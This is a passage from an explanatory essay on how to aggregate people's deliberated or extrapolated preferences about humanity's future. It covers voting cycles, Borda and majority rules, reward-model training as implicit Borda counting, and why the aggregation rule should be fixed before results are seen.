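where *d* is the distance between two rankings and *b* is the listener's bias towards their own opinion, from 0 to 1. When the bias was below 0.73, no cycles remained after deliberation. Between 0.73 and 0.85, with one common way of measuring distance, groups that began without a cycle could end up with one.

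The formula helps to explain why. Suppose the distance between two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other. If *b* is between 3/4 and 5/6, people change their ranking only when they hear its exact reverse, and then by a single swap. Discussion therefore has no further effect once no two people hold opposite rankings. A group divided between ABC, BCA and CAB meets that condition, and if none of the three camps has a majority, its majority preferences form a cycle. More discussion won't remove the cycle, even though everyone has listened and some have compromised.

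Real people give reasons as well as rankings, so Sahrani built another model in which people exchange beliefs about where candidates stand on policies. In simulations, these exchanges reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to single-peaked. Sahrani then tested the model's predictions of opinion change on data from 247 participants in America in One Room, a large US deliberative event. For individual participants, the model predicted less accurately than simply assuming that nobody's opinion would change. The simulations show that strong bias could make deliberation backfire, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

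The order of speakers may matter as well. In a related model, Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, found that early speakers influenced the outcome more than later ones, even when everyone was fully rational. Two meetings with the same members and arguments could then produce different preference profiles, and a researcher could not use any aggregation rule to determine which profile was closer to the extrapolated one.

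### What one person would prefer after hearing the arguments

So far "more considered" has meant what people think at the end of a weekend of deliberation. The decision theorist Olivier Cailloux gives a stricter, formal definition of one person's deliberated preference as one that is stable against counter-arguments. That person, rather than an outside expert, judges whether an argument succeeds.

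Suppose Ana prefers Settle to Wait because a second home would protect humanity from extinction. Someone replies that it would take centuries before a colony could survive on its own, and she switches to Wait. Someone else points out that the work would take just as long if it started later, and she switches back to Settle. If no further argument would move her, Settle over Wait is her deliberated preference. But if her preference depends on which argument she hears first, or if she would keep switching forever, she may not have a deliberated preference on this question.

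A researcher cannot find out whether the order matters to Ana by observing her under both orders, because once she has heard the arguments in one order, she cannot return to her earlier state. A researcher can randomly assign different people to different orders, as Farrar and colleagues did with topics, but this shows only the net effect of the order. Suppose 60 percent of a large sample choose Wait under one order and 50 percent under the other. The share of people whose answer depends on the order could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out. The experiment also would not identify those people.

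Cailloux concludes from this that observations cannot verify a theory that predicts individuals' deliberated preferences, although they may be able to falsify one. If a theory predicts that no argument will move Ana from Settle, a single argument that permanently changes her mind counts against it. If she stays with Settle after fifty arguments, a fifty-first might still have changed her mind, as might the same fifty in another order. A researcher who says what participants "would want on reflection" therefore cannot verify the claim, even if no observation has contradicted it.

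Simulations of people are not yet good enough to get around the problem, even though simulated people can forget the first discussion and start again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested such simulations against a real 2017 poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the records of real respondents and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

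### Circular preferences inside one person

Even a single person's preferences may need a rule. In his later summary of CEV, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever topping they get, they would rather have another.

A person can end up like this by weighing several considerations in a reasonable way. Suppose they judge each pair of toppings by taste, health and price, and choose whichever is better on two of the three:

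| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Onions | Pineapple | Mushrooms |
| Health | Pineapple | Mushrooms | Onions |
| Price | Mushrooms | Onions | Pineapple |

Onions beat pineapple on taste and price, pineapple beats mushrooms on taste and health, and mushrooms beat onions on health and price. This is a majority cycle with considerations in place of voters.

Yudkowsky suggests several ways to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. One could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or work out which pizza they would enjoy most. One could let them choose for themselves, as they clearly prefer, and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned. Or one could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If that answer depended heavily on how someone explained the problem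 to them, he would go back to one of the other methods.

These methods can give different answers. The person might pick onions from a menu of three, enjoy pineapple most, and ask for mushrooms after hearing an explanation of circular preferences. Each method is a rule for turning a person's conflicting choices into something others can act on. Reflection may remove the conflict, for example if the person decides that health matters more than price, but some people may not reach such a decision.

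For a survey, this means that the researcher makes part of the choice of rule before combining different people's answers. A question that asks for a ranking forces each respondent to give a consistent order, so circular preferences never appear in the data. A questionnaire that asks about each pair separately can reveal them, but the researcher then has to decide how to treat the respondents who have them. Leaving those respondents out could change the result if they differ from everyone else.

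### From a weekend to a full extrapolation

Luskin and colleagues define a "full-consideration" attitude as the one a person would have with unlimited information and reflection. This is close to an extrapolated preference, and they say that nobody ever knows what it is. They assume that it exists and argue that open-minded discussion should bring people nearer to it. Their polls measure how much people's attitudes changed, but not how far those attitudes still were from full-consideration ones.

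A small change is especially hard to interpret. Farrar and colleagues point out that opinions on a familiar issue may hardly change because years of good public debate have already brought people close to their fully informed views, or because years of bad debate have fixed their opinions far from those views. Either would produce results like those for the airport. So if participants' views on the far future hardly changed, that would not show that they had reached their extrapolated preferences.

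On eight of the thirteen issues that List and colleagues studied, the Condorcet winner changed over the weekend of deliberation. The best-fitting line also changed on eight issues. If two or three days can change the results on electricity and local taxes, centuries' worth of further thought would probably change the results of a weekend on humanity's future, at least somewhat. This matters less for Armstrong's proposal, which combines people's present wishes before extrapolating them, but extrapolation could still change the combined wish.

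List and colleagues expect S to approach 1 as deliberation increases, with diminishing returns, but they could not test this directly. Even if they are right, researchers would have reason to worry less about cycles, but no reason to leave out the rule.

Researchers can at least find out whether preferences were still changing when the meeting ended. They need three or more questionnaires to do this, because two can show only that something changed in between. In New Haven, some people discussed revenue sharing first. Their rankings became no more orderly after the first session, but their support for voluntary sharing over keeping all revenue under local control continued to grow.

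## On what grounds a rule can be chosen

If the organisers of the invented meeting reported average ranks, they would give Wait 1.75, Stay 2.05 and Settle 2.20, where 1 is a first choice. This is the Borda order, because averaging ranks and adding Borda points always order the options identically. A bar chart of first choices applies plurality. An average of scores from 0 to 10 applies a utilitarian sum, and treats a given score as meaning the same thing from everyone. Researchers who decline to choose a rule therefore still use one. They can do better only if there are grounds for choosing a rule that don't depend on which option it would select.

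### Rules that nobody chose

Developers of language models have used an unstated rule on a large scale. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a "reward model" that gives each answer a score. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

where *r* is the score. This treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared judgment. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when people really do want different things, this kind of training behaves like Borda counting.

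*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores. The best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative equal to the share of such comparisons it actually wins. That share is the answer's Borda score in different units. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted chance, so the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. At the invented meeting, Wait would win 62.5 percent of comparisons with a randomly chosen rival, Stay 47.5 percent and Settle 40 percent, in proportion to their Borda totals of 125, 95 and 80. The paper traces the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

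Real training has limited data and has to generalise to new answers, so it only approximates this result. Many developers also clean the data by replacing divided votes with the majority's answer before they fit the scores. This also changes the aggregation rule, because the fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts wins in majority contests. In Mackie's example, where 51 percent of people rank A first and B second, the change would make A the winner instead of B.

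### Choosing by properties

One ground for choosing a rule is its general properties, or axioms. Arrow's theorem means that every rule lacks something desirable, but people can decide which properties matter most before they see any ballots. Three common rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Data needed | Main advantages | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Full rankings | Always gives a ranking; takes some account of strength | Depends on which other options are on the list |
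| Pairwise majority | A majority for each pair | Each pair's result depends only on that pair | Can produce cycles; ignores strength |
| Utilitarian sum | Strengths that are comparable between people | Always gives a ranking; takes full account of strength | Depends on how people's scales are matched |

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda rule by weakening Arrow's independence condition. He agrees with the condition's purpose, which is to prevent spoilers. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump first and Kasich second, 35 percent rank Kasich first and Trump second, and 25 percent rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump. Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich, whom 60 percent of voters prefer to Trump.

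But independence also stops a rule from using a third option as a clue to how much people care. Suppose 55 percent of voters rank three options Y, X, Z. If the other 45 percent rank them X, Z, Y, then X wins under Borda. If the 45 percent instead rank them X, Y, Z, then Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Maskin thinks this is reasonable, because people who put Z between X and Y probably see a bigger gap between the two. For example, if we know nothing about the options and treat each person's three utilities as random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 1/4 between neighbouring options and 1/2 between first and last.

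His weaker condition requires the collective order of X and Y to stay the same only if each person keeps both the same order of X and Y and the same number of options between them. He proves that Borda is the only rule that meets this condition along with several others that nearly all familiar rules meet, such as treating all people and all options equally.

Maskin assumes that an observer has no advance information to tell the options apart. He notes that this holds when a society adopts a rule well before it knows what it will use the rule for. But the meeting's organisers know their options, and might suspect that many Settle supporters see Wait as only a little worse, since it leaves settlement possible. His argument therefore supports Borda more strongly as a standing policy than as the rule for one known question.

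Even when his condition holds, Borda's rule can change its winner if a near-duplicate option is added. Suppose the organisers add a fourth option, "Stay, but send robotic probes", and everyone ranks it just below Stay. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Stay gets 195, Wait 190, Settle 120 and the new option 95. Stay has overtaken Wait, although nobody ranked the new option first. Language models can produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common in AI training. Pairwise majority would still choose Wait, so it is the safer rule if an interested party writes the list of options.

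When there are only two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats people equally, treats options equally and responds whenever someone changes their mind in an option's favour. With more options, pairwise majority needs an addition to deal with cycles, and this can cause trouble when researchers combine several meetings. Suppose two meetings of 33 people produce these rankings:

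| Ranking | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, Settle, Stay | 14 | 0 |
| Settle, Stay, Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Stay, Wait, Settle | 9 | 16 |
| Wait, Stay, Settle | 0 | 17 |

The first meeting has a cycle. If we drop its narrowest majority, 19 to 14 for Stay over Wait, then Wait wins. Wait also wins the second meeting, by 17 to 16 over Stay. But if we pool the ballots, Stay wins, beating Wait by 35 to 31 and Settle by 42 to 24. With a scoring rule, an option that wins both meetings also wins the pooled ballots, because each option's points add up across meetings. A project that plans to combine meetings from many countries therefore has a reason to prefer a scoring rule, whatever the participants turn out to want.

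### Comparable strengths need a rule too

A utilitarian sum uses the strengths of people's preferences directly, so it doesn't need third options as clues to them. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 also supports it. Suppose that individual and collective preferences between gambles all satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory, and that the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone does. The collective ranking must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and whose wishes prevail in a conflict depends on them.

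Maskin doubts that anyone can measure how strong people's preferences are. To check whether someone prefers Settle to Stay, we can offer them the choice. To find out where Wait lies between the two, we could offer gambles. If a person thinks Wait is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of Settle and a 70 percent chance of Stay, Wait gets 0.3 on a scale from Stay to Settle. But someone who dislikes risk more would demand a higher chance of Settle, even if they felt the same way as the first person about all three outcomes. The answers also put each person on a separate scale.

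Extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another, are one attempt to build a common scale. They would be enough if everyone had the same ones, as Harsanyi thought they did. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman consider what happens if people's extended preferences differ. They count only idealised preferences, excluding irrational ones, so their case resembles CEV when extrapolation succeeds but people still disagree.

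Someone then has to combine the extended preferences. One proposal ranks one person's situation at least as high as another's only if everyone ranks it that way, but this leaves a huge number of comparisons unresolved. Greaves and Lederman would drop independence instead, but they write that "we do not yet know what this aggregation rule might be". A researcher who chooses a utilitarian sum to avoid disputes about combining rankings may face the same dispute when choosing the scale.

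### Choosing by the claim

The claim a study is meant to support can also narrow the choice of rule. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives more weight to strong, unmuddled wishes, so a study of that version of CEV should measure both the strength and the clarity of people's wishes, though most surveys measure neither.

Rankings are a poor substitute for measures of preference strength, even when they include third options. In Yudkowsky's example, the 10 percent prevail over the 60 percent only if each person in the minority counts more than six times as much as each person in the majority. With three options, the Borda rule makes the gap between someone's first and last choices only twice the gap between adjacent choices. The list would need at least eight options, and each member of the minority would have to rank six others between the two in dispute.

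It is easier to ask people directly about the strength and clarity of their preferences. Their answers provide the inputs for a rule like Yudkowsky's but not the missing formula, so the researcher still has to choose one on other grounds. If a study is about what a particular AI would do, researchers should use the rule its designers have published, even if they think another is fairer.

### Asking people which rule is fair

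Researchers could also let the public choose the rule. Berker and colleagues cite evidence that voters often prefer rules that help their favourite candidate, so it is better to hide what the options are when asking. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) did this with 405 students in Zurich, who acted as planners for groups of five online workers. Each option was a way of dividing five tasks, such as transcribing audio and labelling images, among the workers. The planners saw how each worker ranked the options and chose one for the group. They saw the options only as geometric symbols, so they couldn't choose according to their own tastes. Some of the groups were real, and planners didn't know which of their decisions might count.

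With five people and three options, there are 42 profiles that differ in more than the names of the people and options. Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 that distinguish well between known rules. In two of them, C is the majority's favourite and B is everyone's second choice:

| Workers' rankings | Planners who chose C | Planners who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Three CBA, two ABC | 38% | 61% |
| Four CBA, one ABC | 70% | 29% |

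If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place *s*, B gets 5*s* points in both cases, while C gets 3 in the first and 4 in the second. Someone who follows a scoring rule and chooses B must therefore set *s* to at least 0.6 in the first case and at least 0.8 in the second.

Each rule predicts a pattern of choices across the 17 profiles. For every planner, the researchers calculated which rule had most probably produced the observed choices, assuming that people usually follow their rule but sometimes choose at random. The list contained 22 reasonable rules, plus a reversed version of each to catch planners who wanted to hurt the group. They found that:

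- 62.5 percent of planners used scoring rules with *s* above 0.5, which favour compromise more than Borda does.
- The two most common rules were Borda and one that mostly avoids last places.
- Fewer than 5 percent followed pairwise majority, or 10.6 percent if every possible way of handling cycles counts.
- About 1 percent followed plurality.

The rules describe the planners well. For 42 percent of the planners, every choice fitted their assigned rule. When the researchers left out one profile at a time and predicted a planner's choice on it from that planner's other choices, they were right about 85 percent of the time, with partial credit for ties, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

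Planners also inferred how strongly workers preferred one option to another from where they ranked a third, which Maskin's condition allows and Arrow's forbids. In one profile, three workers preferred B to A and two preferred A to B, but one of those two ranked C between A and B. Hardly any planner chose C, yet 63 percent chose A. When the researchers removed C from both the menu and the rankings, fewer than 1 percent chose A.

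The results were similar in a simpler version with 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who decided how to give money to charities. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues found that politicians in Germany also care more about people's least favoured options than their most favoured ones. But when the students in Zurich directed donations to political parties, the share who favoured compromise more than Borda does was about 14 percentage points lower. Their views might also differ for a choice about humanity's long-term future, where much more is at stake than in a $15 task.

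In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a later version published in the *American Economic Review* (2026), Ambuehl and Bernheim add that the principles that make voting hard to manipulate tend to produce outcomes that people find unappealing. When participants have reason to misreport their rankings, researchers may therefore have to choose between a rule that participants consider fair and one that encourages honest answers.

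### Combining views about rules

People's views about rules conflict too, so someone has to combine them. Suppose the hundred participants at the invented meeting rank three rules:

- 40 people: plurality, Borda, runoff
- 35 people: runoff, Borda, plurality
- 25 people: Borda, runoff, plurality

These are the same rankings as before, with rules in place of futures. Plurality, the runoff and Borda each select themselves. Asking the participants how to settle this would again raise the question of which rule to use to combine their answers.

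The regress is harmless if the competing rules give the same result for the original options. At the meeting, Wait wins under pairwise majority and under any scoring rule that makes a second place worth more than a fifth of a first. From the simplest two profiles, Ambuehl and Bernheim roughly estimate that 86 percent of planners give a second place more than a third of the value of a first, and that another 10 percent follow pairwise majority. If the participants had similar views, about 96 percent would favour a rule that selects Wait, and the method of combining their opinions about rules would hardly matter.

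These are also people's present views, which might change after further reflection. Only 3 percent of the students the researchers asked could name Condorcet's paradox, and only 2 percent could name the Borda rule. Someone who likes compromise might become less keen on Borda after learning that a near-duplicate of Stay can defeat Wait. Experts don't necessarily agree with the public, either. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote among 22 voting theorists in which approval voting came first and instant runoff second, although the theorists were also considering how voters might behave strategically. An experiment on fairness is therefore proxy evidence about which rule people would want on reflection, just as the meeting is proxy evidence about which future they would want.

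### Letting the data choose

Berker and colleagues propose a way to choose a rule from the ballots without considering who wins. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The method has four steps:

1. List the rules that would be acceptable.
2. Divide the voters at random into two groups.
3. Apply each rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders. A tie in either ranking counts as half a disagreement.
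4. Repeat this for many random divisions, and choose the rule with the fewest disagreements on average.

The method optimises consistency. It finds the rule whose ranking changes least between random groups of the same voters. At the invented meeting, the averages would be about:

| Rule | Disagreements, out of 3 pairs | Winner among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.83 | Settle |
| Borda | 0.41 | Wait |
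| Pairwise majority | 0.09 | Wait |
| Fewest last places | 0.05 | Wait |

Plurality does badly mainly because Settle has only five more first places than Stay, so which of the two leads often differs between groups. Counting last places does well partly because that narrow lead doesn't affect it.

It is reasonable to want consistency in a study meant to represent more people than it can invite, but a consistent rule can still be wrong or unfair. A rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all options and all voters equally. When they simulated votes as noisy copies of a true ranking, the most consistent rule also came closest to that ranking. This is good evidence for choosing a rule for its consistency when people are estimating a shared answer, but consistency is little help in deciding whose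 wishes should prevail when people want different things.

The method can also make an option do worse when some voters move it up their rankings, because the change can lead to a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that no such method can avoid this if it treats voters equally and has a natural symmetry, meaning that if everyone turns their ranking upside down, the chosen scoring rule turns upside down too. For example, counting first places becomes counting last places. In their tests on simulated and real ballots, options rarely did worse because voters had ranked them higher.

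Whether this counts as choosing in advance depends on what the organisers decide before the vote. The method does not use the options' names, so swapping "Settle" and "Stay" on every ballot would not change the chosen rule. But an organiser who has seen the ballots can still write the list of acceptable rules to get a particular winner. For example, if every rule on the list gives a second place less than a fifth of the value of a first, Settle wins whichever one the method chooses.

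Once someone has fixed the list, the method and the list together form a function from ballots to a result, which is an aggregation rule, although a complicated one. Organisers who record the list, the measure of disagreement and the number of random divisions before the vote have chosen a rule in advance, even though they don't yet know whether it will behave like Borda or like pairwise majority. They should also record how the computer will generate the divisions. Berker and colleagues used only ten divisions in most of their experiments, and with so few, chance could decide between two rules that are nearly equally consistent.

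Berker and colleagues also suggest using the ballots from one round to choose a rule and then "locking in" that rule for later rounds, which makes it harder for anyone to change it to their own advantage. For the later rounds, the rule is chosen in advance in the ordinary sense, but it may not remain the most consistent one. In 21 of the 25 American city elections they examined, at least one rule produced no disagreement between the groups, but it was not the same rule every time.

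## Committing to the rule before the results are seen

Organisers who fix an aggregation rule before the vote give up the chance to switch to a better one later. Readers benefit from this commitment to the extent that leaving the choice open would have weakened the evidence.

### What a free choice does to a report

On the estimating reading, one option is right and each rule is a fallible way of finding it. Suppose a rule selects X with probability 0.8 if X is right and 0.2 if it is not. If the organisers commit to this rule and it selects X, the result favours X by 4 to 1. A reader who began at even odds should now be 80 percent confident in X.

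Now suppose an organiser who hopes for X can choose among three such rules after the vote, and the rules' errors are independent. The organiser can report X unless all three rules give a different result, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008 if X is right and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is not. The organiser therefore reports X with probability 0.992 if X is right and 0.488 if it is not. The report is now only about twice as likely if X is right, so the same reader should be about 67 percent confident in X. With ten rules to choose from, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to 1, and the report would be almost no evidence for X.

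The organiser has counted every vote correctly, but readers go wrong because they treat the report as if only one rule could have produced it. If they knew how freely the organiser could choose the rule, they could correct for it. They would also learn a lot if this organiser failed to report X, because that failure is 64 times as probable when X is wrong as when X is right.

Real rules don't err independently, since they all use the same ballots. The harm depends on how often they err together:

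| How the three rules behave | Chance of reporting X if X is right | Chance if X is wrong | The report favours X by |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| They all agree half the time and err independently otherwise | 0.896 | 0.344 | 2.6 to 1 |
| They err independently | 0.992 | 0.488 | 2.0 to 1 |
| No two ever err together | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 to 1 |

If the rules always agree, the organiser's choice of rule doesn't affect the result. In the psychologists' elections described earlier, plurality, Borda and pairwise majority nearly always picked the same winner. At the invented meeting on humanity's future, the rules disagree, so the choice of rule determines the winner. Someone who reads only "participants favoured Settle" can't tell whether the rules agreed.

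A well-known experiment on extrasensory perception shows the same mechanism. Daniël Lakens, in *Preregistration and Transparency*, describes how the parapsychologist Daryl Bem asked people to guess which of two curtains hid a picture. Bem used five kinds of picture and reported in 2011 that people beat chance with the erotic ones. The p-value was 0.013, so pure guessing would produce a result at least that strong about 1.3 percent of the time. But if nobody can see the future and the five tests are independent, at least one of them will still pass the usual 0.05 threshold 23 percent of the time. A standard correction for five tests lowers the threshold to 0.01, which Bem's result does not meet.

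### Changing the hypothesis to fit the votes

On the defining reading, the rule can't be wrong about the collective preference, so the 4-to-1 calculation doesn't apply. But someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can still pick the definition that gives the answer they want. The five incomes from earlier have a median of 30 thousand dollars and a mean of 100 thousand. A campaigner who wants to show that the typical income is above 50 thousand can look at both figures and then decide that "typical" means the mean, which makes the claim true.

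Before the vote at the invented meeting, "the participants favour Settle" could have meant that Settle would win under plurality, in a runoff or under the Borda rule. Settle won only under plurality, so an organiser who hoped for Settle could adopt that rule after the vote and truthfully report that the participants favoured it. Organisers who hoped for Stay or Wait could use the same ballots to report, just as truthfully, that Stay won in a runoff or that Wait won under Borda.

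Lakens calls a test severe if it is likely to prove a prediction wrong when it is wrong, and right when it is right. None of these organisers has run a severe test of what they hope is true.

Suppose a researcher gives the rules their earlier weights of 0.5 for Borda, 0.3 for pairwise majority and 0.2 for plurality, and that humanity's extrapolated preferences are split in the same proportions as the hundred rankings. Settle then has a 0.2 probability of being the collective preference, and Wait has a 0.8 probability. By choosing plurality after the vote, the researcher raises the probability of Settle from 0.2 to 1. The votes can't justify this increase, because on the defining reading they are not evidence about which rule is right.

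### How much room analysts have

Most evidence about analysts' choices comes from medicine, psychology and economics, where people choose between outcomes or statistical models rather than aggregation rules. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data on 2,053 footballers and the referees they had met to test whether players with darker skin were more likely to get red cards. The estimated odds for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 0.89 times those for the lightest-skinned (slightly lower) to 2.93 times (almost triple). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the answer readily explained the differences.

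Part of the spread may arise because the question is ambiguous. It could mean a simple comparison of how often the two groups get red cards, or the effect of skin tone on players who are otherwise alike, which requires adjusting for things like their position on the field. The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. An analyst who chose between the two questions after seeing the answers would be changing the hypothesis, like the organiser who chooses plurality after the vote.

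*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified to cover different kinds of research. This addresses the objection that people who run such projects pick unusually contestable questions. At least five independent analysts re-examined one claim from each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. All the analysts upheld the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did so in 80.

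The original effects also tended to be larger, with a median of 0.43 standard deviations compared with 0.35 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, but the reanalysts may equally have favoured analyses that gave smaller ones.

These projects show that competent people can get different results from the same data without trying to. Someone who wants a particular result therefore often has a defensible way to reach it. Choosing an aggregation rule probably gives them less freedom than choosing a statistical model, because there are fewer serious candidates and they often give the same result.

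### Whether registration has changed results

Large heart trials found benefits much less often after investigators began registering them before publication. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication, which required investigators to declare a main outcome.

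In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If they had been free to present whichever measure showed a benefit as the main one, between 12 and 14 trials would have looked successful. That is 48 to 56 percent, close to the 57 percent before 2000.

But the comparison can't show that registration caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials. In addition, 12 of the 25 later trials started before 1997, when the law behind the registry was passed, so their investigators can't have registered at the outset, although they may have done so before seeing any results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*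 (2009) also provides a counterexample from cancer research, where registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary articles but only 44 percent of 71 registered reports. The difference is large, but committing researchers to a plan may not explain all of it. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting a paper because its results are disappointing, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt.

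Preregistration seems to have less effect without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not a lower share of positive results or smaller effects.

The level of detail in the plan may explain some of these differences. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant, there should be too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Of the 83 preregistered trials,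 44 also had a detailed analysis plan. Results near the 5 percent threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant in these trials than in preregistered trials without a plan.

This supports detailed plans only weakly. The trials with plans did not differ significantly from unregistered trials, and there was no difference at the 10 percent threshold. More careful researchers may also be more likely to write a plan.

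A vague commitment constrains little. Brodeur and colleagues describe how some economists registered an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" when they could have written "incidence of cardiac arrest". A meeting's organisers would be similarly vague if they promised to report "the option with the broadest support".

Even "we will use the Borda rule" can be too vague, because the rule has several versions for incomplete ballots. Suppose 40 people rank only Settle, 35 rank Wait first, Stay second and Settle third, and 25 rank Stay first, Wait second and Settle third. First place earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1. If unranked options get nothing, Settle wins with 180 points to 155 for Wait and 145 for Stay. If they get 1.5 points each, Wait wins with 215 points to 205 for Stay and 180 for Settle. The organisers need to say in advance how they will count incomplete ballots, or they will still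 be able to choose between versions after seeing the ballots.

### A commitment that nobody had made

Readers also need to know whether a published analysis matches the registered one. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported that 86 percent of attempts to replicate 16 new findings in social and behavioural science had succeeded, compared with an average of about 50 percent in earlier projects. They credited careful practices, including preregistration, and said they had preregistered all their analyses.

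The journal retracted the paper the following year. According to the retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the analyses behind the paper's main claim were not preregistered, and the authors selected measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, adds that it sometimes treated effects from the pilot studies as the original discoveries and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies. She looked for the pilots' preregistrations and found only a handful.

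The authors included prominent advocates of preregistration, so readers had good reason to trust the statement. But a statement that a plan exists is only another summary, so someone has to open the dated document and compare it with the report. This would be easy for an aggregation rule if the document specified the rule and how to count incomplete ballots, since a reader would only have to compare a few sentences.

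### Does it matter when someone thought of the hypothesis?

One philosophical objection to rewarding early commitment is that evidence supports a hypothesis because of how the two are related, and that relation doesn't depend on when the hypothesis was proposed. If a profile of preferences makes it probable that Wait is the right answer, it does so no matter when the researcher thought of the Borda rule. John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921, while others have held that only successful predictions can support a hypothesis.

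*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests an intermediate position, that accommodating data (building a theory around results one already has) is a defective method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. Overfitting means fitting a theory so closely to one set of data that it captures accidental features and fails on new data.

Committing to the rule in advance helps with some choices of rule. If Settle leads by chance at one meeting and the organisers adopt plurality for that reason, the lead may disappear at the next. They could guard against this by using half the ballots to choose the rule and the other half to report the result.

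But the check wouldn't catch the organiser who chooses plurality because they want Settle to win. When the rules disagree about a whole population, as in the earlier case of a million people, Settle would almost certainly win under plurality and lose under Borda in both halves, so new data won't show that the choice was a mistake.

The objection is right that the probability of the ballots doesn't depend on what the organiser was hoping for. But most readers see a report that "X won" instead of the ballots, and the probability of that report does depend on the organiser's hopes. If X is wrong, an organiser who wants X to win and can choose among three independent rules after seeing the results will report that X won with probability 0.488, compared with 0.2 for one who committed to a single rule beforehand. The date the rule was fixed matters because it indicates which process produced the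 report.

It also explains why lying about the date seems so serious. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who already has her data and pretends that she predicted them, and quotes the view that this would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". The lie may hide a search through many theories or rules, and readers who believe it will give the result more weight than it deserves. This could justify the harsh comparison even if the date itself has no bearing on how well the data support a theory.

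### Readers who can see the ballots

If readers have all the rankings, they can apply any rule themselves. Rubin (2020) argues more generally, in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, that public data and materials let other people identify and test hypotheses that the original researchers left out.

The argument is strong for aggregation rules. With three options there are only six complete rankings, so the organisers can publish the whole profile in six numbers. A reader who applies all three independent rules also learns more than a report using one rule fixed in advance could show. If all three rules choose X, the evidence favours X by 64 to 1. If two do, it favours X by 4 to 1, and if only one does, it counts against X by 4 to 1. The organiser who is free to choose the rule would report "X won" in all three cases.

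Readers can't easily check whether the published results are complete. The organisers may have held votes on three days and published one, or dropped a question whose answers they disliked. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of survey experiments whose original questionnaires were on record. It found that about 40 percent of the published reports left out some experimental conditions, and about 70 percent left out some outcomes. If a document written before the meeting lists every planned vote, readers can notice when one is missing. The list of votes matters more than the choice of rule for detecting such omissions.

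### What commitment cannot prevent

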